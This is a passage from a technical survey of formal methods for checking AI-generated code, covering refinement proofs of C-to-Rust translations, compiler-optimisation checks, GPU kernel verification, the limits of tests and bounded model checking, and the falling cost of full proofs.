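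Library functions are also described by what they do to lists. C's `sort` takes two pointers and Rust's takes a pointer and a length, but each replaces a list with its sorted version. So if the two copies represent the same list before the calls, they still do afterwards.

The proof for the loops needs an invariant that connects the two programs. Here, the invariant is that both copies hold the same sorted list and the C index `i` is one more than the position where Rust's current pair begins, so each iteration compares the same two elements in both programs. Either both loops stop with the same answer, or both continue and the invariant still holds. This argument needs no unwinding bound, and the same method works for loops that never end.

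If A ⊑ B means that A refines B, the whole proof is a chain:

Rust ⊑ Rust′ ⊑ C″ ⊑ C′ ⊑ C

Rust′ is the Rust program with the code of its library functions inserted. C′ is the C program with extra bookkeeping for the proof, and C″ also has the library code inserted. Kim and colleagues proved three of the four links once for all programs. The remaining link, Rust′ ⊑ C″, depends on the particular translation, and an agent writes its proof. Rocq checks that proof, and R2C2 makes sure the agent hasn't added assumptions.

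If the agent decides that the link is false, it has to propose an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 runs both programs on that input and discards the input if the C program triggers undefined behaviour.

### What R2C2 found

Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol translate VERT's C programs, now counted as 519, into safe Rust. GPT-6.1 Sol then wrote the proofs. They also ran VERT and RustAssure on the same translations:

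| Tool | Translations validated | Difference reported | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

In the first row, "validated" means a proof for executions of any length, while in the other two it means only that the tool found no difference within its limits. Excluding the seven failures, R2C2 averaged 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, with medians of 13.0 minutes and $1.09. The most expensive case, with three nested loops, took more than five hours and cost $44.31.

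VERT reported a difference for 132 translations, but R2C2 proved 120 of them correct, and none of VERT's counterexamples for those 120 was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had supplied invalid inputs, such as an array with a length that didn't match it. In another 32, VERT had required equal results instead of refinement, for example where the C program has undefined behaviour and the Rust program panics. In the remaining 23, VERT had changed the code's behaviour while preparing it.

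Only three of R2C2's own 26 counterexamples exposed wrong translations. One of these programs stores the length of a string in an `int`:

```c
int n = strlen(s);
int arr[n + 1];
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    arr[i] = s[i - 1] - '0';
```

For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, converting the length to `int` sets `n` to 3, so the C program processes three characters and continues. The Rust version also creates a four-element array, but it loops over the whole string and panics at the first index outside the array. An ordinary test is unlikely to use a string of more than four billion characters. The C behaviour looks like a mistake, and some maintainers would prefer the panic, but the translation doesn't preserve the original behaviour.

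The other two wrong translations differ from the original C only when the computer runs out of memory. C's `calloc` then returns a null pointer, whereas Rust's `vec!` panics. Kim and colleagues accept that a developer might call these translations correct.

The 23 false counterexamples come from comparing compiled code instead of source code. In one program, the C source computes `sum + 1`, which is undefined when `sum` is the largest `int`. Clang compiled this to an addition that wraps around, which the compiler is free to do. The LLVM IR from C then had a definite result while the Rust version panicked, so the refinement check on the IR failed even though the C source allows the panic.

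The programs average only 13 lines, and R2C2's library descriptions covered only the functions that these programs use, so the 94% success rate is probably too optimistic for unfamiliar code. In a case study on a 312-line image library, the agent needed 12.6 hours to prove the function that reads a file and 7.0 hours to prove the one that writes it. That may be acceptable for a stable library that many programs depend on, but it is too slow for a check after every edit.

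### What the proof still takes on trust

Rocq can check the proof only against the definitions it receives. Kim and colleagues list the parts that a user has to trust:

- Rocq's small core, which checks the proofs
- the definitions of program behaviour and refinement
- the parser that brings LLVM IR into Rocq
- the formal definition of LLVM IR, including its memory
- the descriptions of library functions

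To extend the result from LLVM IR to the C source and the final Rust binary, a user must also trust the compilers. The proof covers only inputs that meet restrictions, such as requiring a non-empty list, that the researchers chose by hand for each program.

Developers don't have to trust the agent that writes the proof, but they do have to trust or check the one that decides which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument, because that decision becomes part of the theorem. The paper's claim that nobody needs to trust the agents is therefore only partly true. Suppose a C function computes `a - b` and the translation accidentally swaps its parameters. If the agent matched the arguments by role instead of position, R2C2 could prove the translation correct, although a caller that kept the old order would get a result with the wrong sign. Developers should check the matching, which they can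 do quickly.

An equivalence proof can also depend on the build settings. The compiled Rust shown in the paper wraps on overflow, as a release build does, and so does an unsigned `+` in C. A proof can therefore hold for that build but not for a debug build, which panics on overflow by default.

### Checking optimised code with Alive2

Alive2 checks the rewrites that compilers make to LLVM IR. It encodes a function before and after the change as formulas, then uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the new version behaves in a way the original doesn't allow. According to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), LLVM's developers rely on Alive2 to check new optimisations because manual testing can't reliably catch subtle errors.

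LLVM IR has a milder form of undefined behaviour as well. An overflowing addition marked as non-wrapping produces a special value called poison, which spreads through later calculations and does harm only when the program needs a definite value, for example to choose a branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement with three cases:

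- If the old function triggers undefined behaviour immediately, the new one may do anything.
- If the old function returns poison, the new one may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger undefined behaviour immediately.
- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

*LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) used Alive2 to check loops that a language model had rewritten so that one instruction processes several array elements at once. Of 149 rewritten loops, 125 gave the same checksums as the originals in tests. Alive2 showed that 37 of those 125 weren't equivalent to the originals, even though they had passed the tests. It verified 57 and left 31 undecided. The 57 verifications hold only up to the number of iterations that Alive2 unrolled.

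In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a specially trained language model rewrites code and generates a new version when Alive2 rejects the first. The system didn't outperform the conventional optimiser it learned from. Such a system also has to measure whether the new code is faster, because refinement doesn't require a speed-up and an unchanged program always passes.

Alive2 works with fixed integer widths, and a rewrite can be correct at one width and wrong at another. For example, replacing `x + x` with `x << 1` is correct for 32-bit integers. LLVM also has one-bit integers, for which `x << 1` produces poison, whereas `x + x` is always 0. Alive2 can also time out on long or complicated formulas.

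To get past these limits, Liao and colleagues use Lean, another proof assistant. Their tool, Trivet, writes the refinement theorem and an outline of the proof without a language model. The outline separates the cases in which the old function has undefined behaviour and settles most of them automatically. A language model then tries to complete the proof and, in a parallel process, searches for a counterexample. Lean checks whichever proof or counterexample the model produces.

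Trivet proved all 74 valid transformations in the evaluation, including ten on which Alive2 had timed out, and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Using the outline produced 26 more proofs than asking for the whole proof at once, and cut the average cost by 88% on the cases that both methods solved. The transformations were compiler rewrites, mostly a few instructions long, so the results don't show how well Trivet would handle a whole function reorganised by a language model.

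### GPU kernels

Language models also rewrite programs written with PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, as faster GPU kernels. A kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at the same time. The PyTorch program is the specification, but the kernel can fail in ways that the original can't, such as through a data race, where two threads write to the same memory without coordination.

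*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) tested kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for 100 PyTorch programs. The system first has a language model annotate each kernel for VerCors, a deductive verifier based on separation logic. Every memory location has a total permission of 1, and a thread needs all of it to write but can read with any fraction. While one thread can write to a location, no other thread can read or write it, so a successful proof rules out data races as well as invalid memory accesses.

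VerCors proved 74 of the 100 kernels safe in this sense. Another 17 failed because the solver was unstable: a small change to the annotations could make a proof succeed or fail. The agent couldn't find suitable annotations for the other nine. The contracts often fix details such as 256 threads per block, so the proof applies only when the program launches the kernel with those settings. ProofWright took about three minutes per kernel on average.

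Chatterjee and colleagues motivate the method with a kernel written by GPT-4.1 that passed repeated tests despite a data race. The kernel processes numbers in groups of four and handles up to three leftover numbers separately. The race arises because several blocks of threads can write the same leftover result. In the printed code, however, this happens only if a block has one or two threads, far fewer than usual, and even then the threads all write the same value. The example is therefore weak evidence that the tests missed a practical failure, although a verifier should still flag code that is unsafe for some launch settings.

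ProofWright also tries to prove that the kernel computes what the PyTorch program does:

1. An ordinary program translates the PyTorch operations into Rocq definitions.
2. A language model writes its own Rocq description of the kernel and proves that the two descriptions agree.
3. The language model converts the result into a postcondition for VerCors.
4. VerCors checks the actual kernel against that postcondition.

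The proof succeeded for 14 kernels, in which each thread computes a single output independently. Three more programs have two kernels each, and the proof succeeded for one kernel but not for the one that adds up the results. The Rocq definitions mostly use whole numbers, so they don't capture the rounding of floating-point arithmetic.

No tool checks the third step, so the researchers compared the postconditions with the Rocq definitions by hand. The paper's example shows what can go wrong. It uses the PyTorch operation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The Rocq description correctly uses the formula (x + |x|) / 2, but the printed postcondition and kernel both use x + |x| / 2, which gives −1 instead of 0 for x = −2. The missing parentheses may be a printing error. If they aren't, VerCors correctly proved that the kernel meets its postcondition, even though the kernel doesn't compute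 ReLU.

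## Defects that tests and review miss, and defects that formal tools miss

Formal tools have found bugs that other methods missed. Kani found eleven in Rust projects, BMC-Agent found two in the heavily fuzzed program jq, and R2C2 found three wrong translations. But in each case researchers reported what the tool found, so the results don't show what it missed.

A fair comparison would run every method on the same programs and with similar effort, because comparing five quick tests with an hour of solver time shows little about testing. It would also need a ground truth that none of the methods supplies, such as a crash on an input that the program is meant to accept. No study of generated code appears to meet all three conditions.

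### Why rare values escape tests

The expression `n - 1` overflows for only one 32-bit value of `n`, the smallest `int`. A uniformly random test has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of hitting it. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give the general formula. If a share ε of all inputs fails, the chance that k random tests all pass is

(1 − ε)ᵏ

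For ε = 2⁻³², a million tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the failure, and reaching a 50% chance takes about three billion. If only one exact pair of 32-bit values triggers the failure, that number rises to about 10¹⁹. An SMT solver works out the failing value from the formula, so it doesn't depend on luck.

However, few testers choose all their inputs this way. The smallest `int` is one of the first values a careful tester would try. Random inputs would often trigger the overflow in `percent`, because about 99% of the possible values of `part` cause it whenever `whole` is positive. Tests miss it because people test percentages with small numbers. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a similar case in Java's standard library, where the sum of two array positions in a binary search could overflow. Nobody noticed for nearly a decade, because the test arrays were never large enough.

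Solvers have the clearest advantage when the values that cause a failure are neither typical nor obvious limits. In s2n-quic, a fuzzer missed such packet sizes in 16.8 million runs.

### An overflow formula applied to thousands of programs

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports much more dramatic figures. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, the analyzer used in the study. Seven language models answered 500 prompts each, and COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 responses as vulnerable. The paper also reports that six other tools missed 97.8% of the findings that a solver had confirmed, and that the models identified 78.7% of the flaws in their own code when asked to review it.

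The 55.8% is an average over five equally large groups of prompts. The rates range from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic, so a different mix of prompts would give a different average. A solver confirmed only 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 flagged results, and the rest were flagged because they matched a pattern.

In the paper's main example, COBALT first looks for an allocation like this one without an overflow check:

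```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An `int` usually takes four bytes. COBALT asks the SMT solver Z3 whether any 32-bit value of `n` satisfies

(4 × n) mod 2³² < n

Z3 can return n = 2³⁰ + 1. Multiplying n by the 4-byte integer size gives 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic, so `malloc` reserves space for one integer instead of the roughly one billion the program needs.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula contains nothing from the rest of the program. Z3 therefore gives the same answer for every allocation of this form, even if the function's only caller passes 10. In effect, COBALT flags code as vulnerable because it matches the pattern, and Z3 adds an example value. CBMC would include any earlier check on `n` in its formula. *Agentic Model Checking* recommends separating active bugs from latent ones, which COBALT can't do with this formula.

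On most desktop and server computers, the product doesn't wrap either. `sizeof` gives a value of type `size_t`, which usually has 64 bits there, so C converts `n` to 64 bits before multiplying. With n = 2³⁰ + 1, the program requests just over 4 GiB, and `malloc` either provides it or returns a null pointer. On a 32-bit microcontroller, the product can wrap if `n` can get that large, so a warning about the pattern can still be useful.

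Blain and Noiseux also selected seven findings and wrote small programs to trigger them. They ran the C programs with AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that reports invalid memory accesses during a run. They report that six of the seven caused "real memory corruption crashes", but only four of the six were memory faults. The other two were a cracked password hash and an SQL injection. One of the four was a request for too much memory, which doesn't corrupt anything. The runs show that certain lines fail when given certain values, but not that a real caller would supply those values. The seven selected findings are also weak evidence about the other thousand.

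The 97.8% refers to 88 of 90 findings in an earlier set of 250 results. COBALT's own output is the ground truth, so COBALT can't miss anything by this measure. A tool that doesn't warn about a harmless allocation that COBALT flagged is counted as missing a vulnerability. 22 of the 90 findings are in Python, where ordinary integers grow instead of wrapping around. The paper explains only the overflow formula, so it's unclear what Z3 proved about the Python findings.

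The language models were shown 89 pieces of their own code that COBALT had flagged, and they classified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The test included only flagged code, so classifying everything as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

### Scanners and reviewers

Some language models do review code that way. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three bug finders and two language models on the same generated Python programs, then checked a sample by hand. Their results cover 42 programs, half of them insecure:

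| Tool or reviewer | Insecure programs flagged, of 21 | Secure programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged all 42 programs as insecure, so it caught every flawed program but did not distinguish them from the secure ones. CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 insecure programs. On a larger set of tasks, CodeQL rated about 99% of one language model's programs secure, compared with 75% for Bandit and 65% for Bearer.

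Even the result of a manual check can be debatable. Dai and colleagues give an example of a command injection that CodeQL missed, in a program that runs a user-supplied shell script without inspecting it. But the task was to run that script, so any correct program would do this.

Counting code that doesn't work also overstates security. According to *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs from one method secure, but only 15.5% both worked and passed all the security checks.

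Current language models are better reviewers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight of them on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into C, C++ and Rust projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of the changes, the researchers confirmed the vulnerability by running an attack input, which triggered it after the change but not before the change or after the repair. A model got credit only if it explained the cause. However, the ground truth and scoring weren't fully independent of the models tested, because the eight included Claude Sonnet 5, which drafted most of the reference explanations, and Claude Opus 5.5, which judged the answers.

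Of the eight reviewers, Grok 4.6 found the most of the 265 vulnerabilities (78.1%) and MiniMax M3 found the fewest (32.5%). All eight missed the same 23. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. On average, the reviewers found nearly three quarters of the memory errors but only about half of the logic errors. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, but the four best reviewers reported only 4% to 14% fewer problems after the repair than before it. Some of the problems they still reported may have been real.

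AutoSOUP exposed two thirds of the known vulnerabilities in its test, taking an average of 2.2 hours and $3.00 per component, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of the vulnerabilities in Yang and colleagues' collection, taking an average of 1.4 minutes and $0.44 per change. Nobody has run a formal tool on the same changes, and the programs and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the figures give no reason to assume that a bounded model checker finds more bugs than a good AI reviewer. Unlike a review, though, a bounded model checker can also prove that a particular error is impossible under stated assumptions.

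Language models are less dependable when asked whether a program can ever violate a given property. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models gave 1,217 wrong answers, of which 1,069 were missed violations and 148 were false alarms. The most common cause was overlooking the particular inputs or paths that lead to the violation, which a solver searches for.

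Human reviewers can miss flaws in generated code too. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None of them produced a fully secure program, and many didn't realise this. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelancers wrote code to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant suggested MD5, an insecure hash function that a memory-safety checker wouldn't flag. The developers' trust in the assistant's code was high.

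### Programs that had passed their tests

Better tests would find some of the bugs that tests now miss. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports on generated solutions that had passed the LiveCodeBench benchmark's tests and were then submitted to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

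A test needs the right expected result as well as good inputs, just as a functional proof needs the right contract. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults in generated code, even when they were created starting from failing inputs and a description of the intended behaviour. A project's existing tests may also not cover the requested change at all. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) lists empty patches among the incorrect ones, and an empty patch passes every test and safety check that the old code passed.

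The clearest count of generated programs that passed tests but failed a formal check comes from the rewritten loops described earlier, where Alive2 refuted 37 of 125, using the original loops as the ground truth. Amrollahi and colleagues looked for similar cases among programs that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 had written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Of 382 programs that passed their tests, the same models proved 66 correct and refuted none. The other 316 were undecided, and the researchers accept that most are probably correct.

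Their paper also describes six bugs in Python projects that the projects' test suites had missed. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one function is meant to rearrange a list so that every element moves. It compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] unchanged. The faulty version violates the researchers' Lean specification, but they wrote that specification from the bug report, and a test based on the same report would also have exposed the bug.

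For C++, Mahmud and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They ran 4,962 contest programs, 995 of them by people, on the contests' public tests. Sanitizers, including AddressSanitizer and a similar option for undefined behaviour, watched each run. ESBMC then checked the same programs:

| | ESBMC: violation | ESBMC: success | ESBMC: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers: violation | 120 | 99 | 438 |
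| Sanitizers: no violation | 1,160 | 783 | 2,362 |

The 1,160 programs in the lower left don't necessarily contain bugs that the tests missed, because many of ESBMC's counterexamples use inputs that the contest rules exclude. Among the programs with a verdict, ESBMC reported a violation in 55% of those that had failed under the sanitizers and in 60% of those that hadn't. Its verdict was therefore almost useless for predicting which programs fail on ordinary inputs. This result is due more to the settings described earlier than to bounded model checking itself. A harness that enforced each problem's input limits would have been a fairer test.

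Whether generated or human-written programs were flagged more often depended on the tool. The sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones, while ESBMC flagged the human programs slightly more often. The sanitizers also flagged 14 of the 764 generated programs that gave the right output on every test.

### What safety checks don't look for

The following function can pass every built-in safety check:

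```c
int delete_record(struct user *u, int id) {
    if (id < 0 || id >= MAX_RECORDS) return -1;
    records[id].deleted = 1;
    return 0;
}
```

If the array has `MAX_RECORDS` elements, CBMC can prove that every access is valid. But the function never uses `u`, so any user can delete any record. Other kinds of defect also leave memory and arithmetic intact:

| Defect | Example | What could expose it |
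|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement | A report leaves out incomplete records that the user wanted to keep | A question to the user, or a test that the user has approved |
| Missing authorisation | `delete_record` ignores who is asking | A test with an ordinary user's account, or an assertion about `u` |
| Injection through strings | A program copies search text into an SQL query, in a buffer with plenty of room | A data-flow analysis, or a test with malicious text |
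| Misordered calls | A server sends a message and encrypts it afterwards | An assertion before the send that the message is encrypted |
| Timing | A password check stops at the first wrong character, so its running time reveals how many were right | Measurements, or a tool that checks whether secrets affect the running time |
| Concurrency | Two threads both see a balance of $100, and each pays out $100 | A tool that explores the order of the threads' steps, with an assertion about the balance |

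Wrong requirements may be the most common of these defects. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than 80% were visible in a plain-English description of what the program did. Of those, 43.6% to 46.7% arose because the prompt left something open and the model made a plausible but unwanted choice. The tasks came from a benchmark, so that share partly depends on how vague the benchmark's prompts are.

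A check that looks only for crashes can accept a wrong fix. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a fix by Claude that stopped a program from crashing but left its output empty. The unit tests exposed the problem immediately.

A formal tool can check authorisation or the order of calls once somebody has stated the rule. Timing is harder to check because the formulas that CBMC and Kani build describe values, not how long a step takes. A program without data races can still have concurrency bugs. For example, if two threads each lock an account to read the balance, release the lock, and lock it again to change the balance, both can pay out the same $100.

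Reviewers struggle with concurrency too. Yang and colleagues tested eight language models, and none found more than six of the ten concurrency vulnerabilities in the test collection. Claude Opus 5.5 found all ten when it ran inside Anthropic's security-review program, which cost about ten times as much and produced more findings for a developer to read.

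## What a bounded or partial guarantee establishes

A code review ends with a list of problems that the reviewer noticed. A clean result from a bounded model checker covers every execution the tool searched, but only those executions. Written out in full, it is a conditional statement:

> No execution within the loop bounds violates any enabled check, provided that the input meets the harness's assumptions and the code outside the scope behaves as its stand-ins do.

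This statement is also true, but vacuous, if the harness allows no executions or if the checks would pass whatever the code did.

Someone has to choose the bounds, the environment model and the checks. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from Kolyakov and colleagues' study of 2,005 checks, 1,320 for CBMC and 685 for Kani. Only 5.2% of the checks had signs of AI assistance in their commit histories. The true share is probably higher, because an AI assistant drafted Hifitime's contracts, yet Hifitime isn't among the projects with such signs. Even so, the study mostly describes human work, and language models may make different mistakes.

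### Assumptions about the inputs

In the study, 63% of the checks state at least one assumption about the inputs. An assumption is false if a real caller can break it, as in the record-count example, where `ret < 10` excluded the one value that caused the overflow. Language models make this kind of mistake too. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, o4-mini wrote a precondition that required k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list, although k could also equal that number. A proof under this precondition would not cover the boundary case, where off-by-one errors are most likely.

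Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they exclude everything. Delmas and colleagues warn that `assume(false)` makes any proof pass. Few programmers would write that line, but Kolyakov and colleagues found a harness with the same effect in `x86_64`, a Rust library for low-level processor features. Its central lines are roughly these:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
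```

`A` and `B` are different addresses, so no address can equal both. At least one of the two comparisons is therefore always true, which makes `p` always true. In the proof for addresses that shouldn't cause a panic, `panic_mode` is false. The assumption then requires true to equal false, which leaves Kani with no execution to check. Kani reported success, and would have done so even if the library's function were wrong for every address.

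Adding an assertion of `false` at the end of the harness, as KaPilot does, would have exposed the mistake, because the assertion would have passed when it should fail. A coverage report can also help. Kolyakov and colleagues found eight checks with low coverage in which every execution stopped before reaching the intended assertions.

### Stand-ins for missing code

About 31% of the checks replace a function with a stand-in. Roughly half of these stand-ins are contracts that the tool has verified against the real function, so their risk depends on how weak the contract is. Another 39% of the stand-ins are ordinary code in the harness file. If such a stand-in never returns an error code that the real function can return, the check skips the caller's handling of that error, and error handling is often the least tested part of a program.

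Only one of the 24 projects, Firecracker, has a harness for checking the stand-ins themselves. It confirms that the replacement for the system clock never goes backwards.

### Loop bounds

An explicit loop bound appears in 54% of the checks. The largest bound in a check has a median of 2, although one check goes up to 1,515.

Even with a bound of 2, the result is complete for a harness if all its unwinding assertions pass, and the conditional statement no longer needs the words "within the loop bounds". All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, and only two checks failed because of them.

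Even when the unwinding assertion passes, the harness's assumptions can limit the proof. Suppose a function loops over a buffer and the harness assumes that the buffer has at most two elements. The unwinding assertion passes with a bound of 2, but the proof is complete only for buffers of up to two elements, and a bug that needs a third could still exist. The size limits in a harness therefore deserve the same attention as the loop bounds.

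### Checks that are off and checks that can't fail

A clean result covers only the checks that were enabled. The Kani projects leave every optional check off, including the one for values that are invalid for their type. The CBMC projects enable about half of their optional checks, but only two of the twelve projects check for memory leaks. Defaults also change between versions. FreeRTOS still uses CBMC 5.95.1, so it lacks several checks that version 6 enables by default.

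Most projects add assertions or contracts of their own, and these can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. The following postcondition, slightly tidied, comes from `mlkem-native`, a C library for encryption that should resist quantum computers:

```c
ensures(forall(i, 0, len,
    r[i] == (b == 0 ? x[i] : old(r)[i])))
```

The function should copy the array `x` into `r` if `b` is 0, and otherwise leave `r` unchanged. `old(r)` is meant to give the contents of `r` before the call, but `r` is a pointer, so `old(r)` saves only the array's address. After the call, `old(r)[i]` and `r[i]` refer to the same memory, and the contract compares each element with itself. If `b` is 1, the function could fill `r` with zeros and still satisfy this contract.

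The tests that expose contradictory assumptions wouldn't detect this problem. Executions reach the end of the function, so an assertion of `false` there would fail as it should, and coverage could be perfect. A deliberate bug would reveal the problem. If a programmer changed the function to clear `r` when `b` is 1, the check should fail, and a pass would show that the contract doesn't protect the old contents.

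This mistake affects eight harnesses, and conditions like the one in `x86_64` affect another eight. Of the 35 harnesses with specification errors, 34 still verified successfully. That is less than 2% of all the checks, but the count is probably too low because a researcher reviewed only the properties that a language model reported as suspicious.

### From one harness to a whole project

The median check runs in 0.62 seconds, so a coding agent could repeat the relevant checks after every edit. Running times differ by up to four orders of magnitude among checks that cover similar amounts of code, partly because loops and stand-ins affect running time more than the number of lines does.

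The median check covers 98% of the lines it could reach, and 45% of checks cover all of them. Only 7% cover less than half, most often because the harness fixes an input or setting that should have varied.

Coverage of the whole project is much lower. The projects have between 35 and 12,570 functions, and the harnesses in any one project cover at most 264. Coverage is often nearly complete in small libraries, but the share falls steeply as projects grow. In FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, an embedded networking library, the harnesses cover only 42% of the functions, even though a function counts as covered if a single line of it is executed. So the fact that a large project uses Kani or CBMC is little evidence about any particular function in it.

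### What remains trusted

A result can meet all its conditions and still be wrong, because it depends on components that nobody has verified. Engineers call these the trusted computing base. For a bounded model checker, they include:

- **The checker and its solver.** The FormAI programs alone exposed seventeen bugs in ESBMC.
- **The compiler.** Kani analyses an intermediate form of the program, and the Rust compiler then produces the machine code in later steps that Kani doesn't check.
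- **The hardware model.** CBMC has to know the size of an `int` on the target machine, and it assumes that the processor carries out each operation correctly.
- **The code left out.** This covers everything beyond the harness, including libraries, build scripts and the operating system.

Proofs that cover every execution also have a trusted base, and bugs tend to turn up there. `lean-zip` is a compression library with proofs that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. An analysis on kirancodes.me describes two bugs outside those proofs. One was in the code that reads ZIP headers, which had no theorems and passed an unchecked size from the file to a memory allocation. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's C++ runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

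Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over ten years, bugs in verified cryptographic libraries kept appearing in stubs, wrappers and interface code, while large verified components stayed free of them. But verified code can still be wrong if its specification is wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) identifies a wrong rounding constant in the mathematical specification for the decompression code in libcrux, one of those libraries. Symbolic Software was in an open dispute with Cryspen at the time, but others can easily check the constant.

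When a proof covers the finished machine code, users don't have to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for a proof that covers a complete Linux program on ordinary x86 processors. Users have to trust a formal description of the processor's instructions instead. In Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (2026), AI agents proved security properties of the machine code of `libsignal`, which implements the Signal messaging protocol. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor description. Lean checks the proof, but people have to judge whether those 26,000 lines are right.

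### How the cost of full proof has fallen

Full proof used to be practical only for a few systems. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

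Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had small programs that pass arbitrary input to it. These programs became the formal specifications. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, roughly 33 lines per instruction. A person could not read that much proof, but Rocq checks it automatically.

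These proofs are still conditional. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A check with an unwinding bound of 2 would cover a tiny part of the same executions.

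The property is narrow, however, and close to what CBMC's built-in checks cover. A library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy it. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for its compressed data format.

The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. An attempted proof can expose such a bug because it must cover inputs the fuzzer never tried.

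### Light checks or full proof

The following table compares several ways of checking generated code. The costs come from different programs, so they are only a rough guide.

| Approach | Human effort | Machine cost | What a clean result covers | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic harnesses with built-in checks | Almost none | About 69 minutes for over 16,000 harnesses in Rust's standard library | Common runtime errors in many functions | Wrong results, and functions the tool skips |
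| Unit proof for one component | About 72 minutes by hand, or a review of the assumptions if AutoSOUP writes it | About $3 and two hours to generate, usually seconds to rerun | Memory safety of the component, for the modelled callers | False assumptions and low loop bounds |
| Deductive proof | Review of every contract | Repeated attempts by a language model, plus solver time | Every execution that meets the preconditions | Contracts that require too little |
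| Refinement proof of a translation | Check of how the arguments and results correspond | $2.91 on average for very short programs with R2C2 | Every execution, compared with the original program | Mistakes in the original, and the compilers |
| Proof about machine code | Expert work on the specification and processor model | Very high, with hundreds of thousands of lines of proof per program | Every execution of the compiled program, for the stated property | A narrow or wrong specification, and the hardware model |

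The first argument for broad, light checks is coverage. If harnesses cover at most 264 functions in a project with thousands, extending simple checks to the rest will probably find more bugs than strengthening existing proofs. Built-in checks also need no statement of what the code should do, so they avoid mistakes like the one in `mlkem-native`. They run quickly enough to keep up with an agent that changes the code many times a day. A machine-code proof, by contrast, applies only to one compiled program, so even a compiler upgrade may require a new proof.

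Full proof makes more sense where a single missed input could do great damage, because an attacker needs only one and may look for it beyond the bound of a lighter check. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends full proof for widely used code bases of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted. For larger code bases and shorter timelines, it suggests also considering other security measures.

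Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that developers can verify much more software if proofs become much cheaper. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it.

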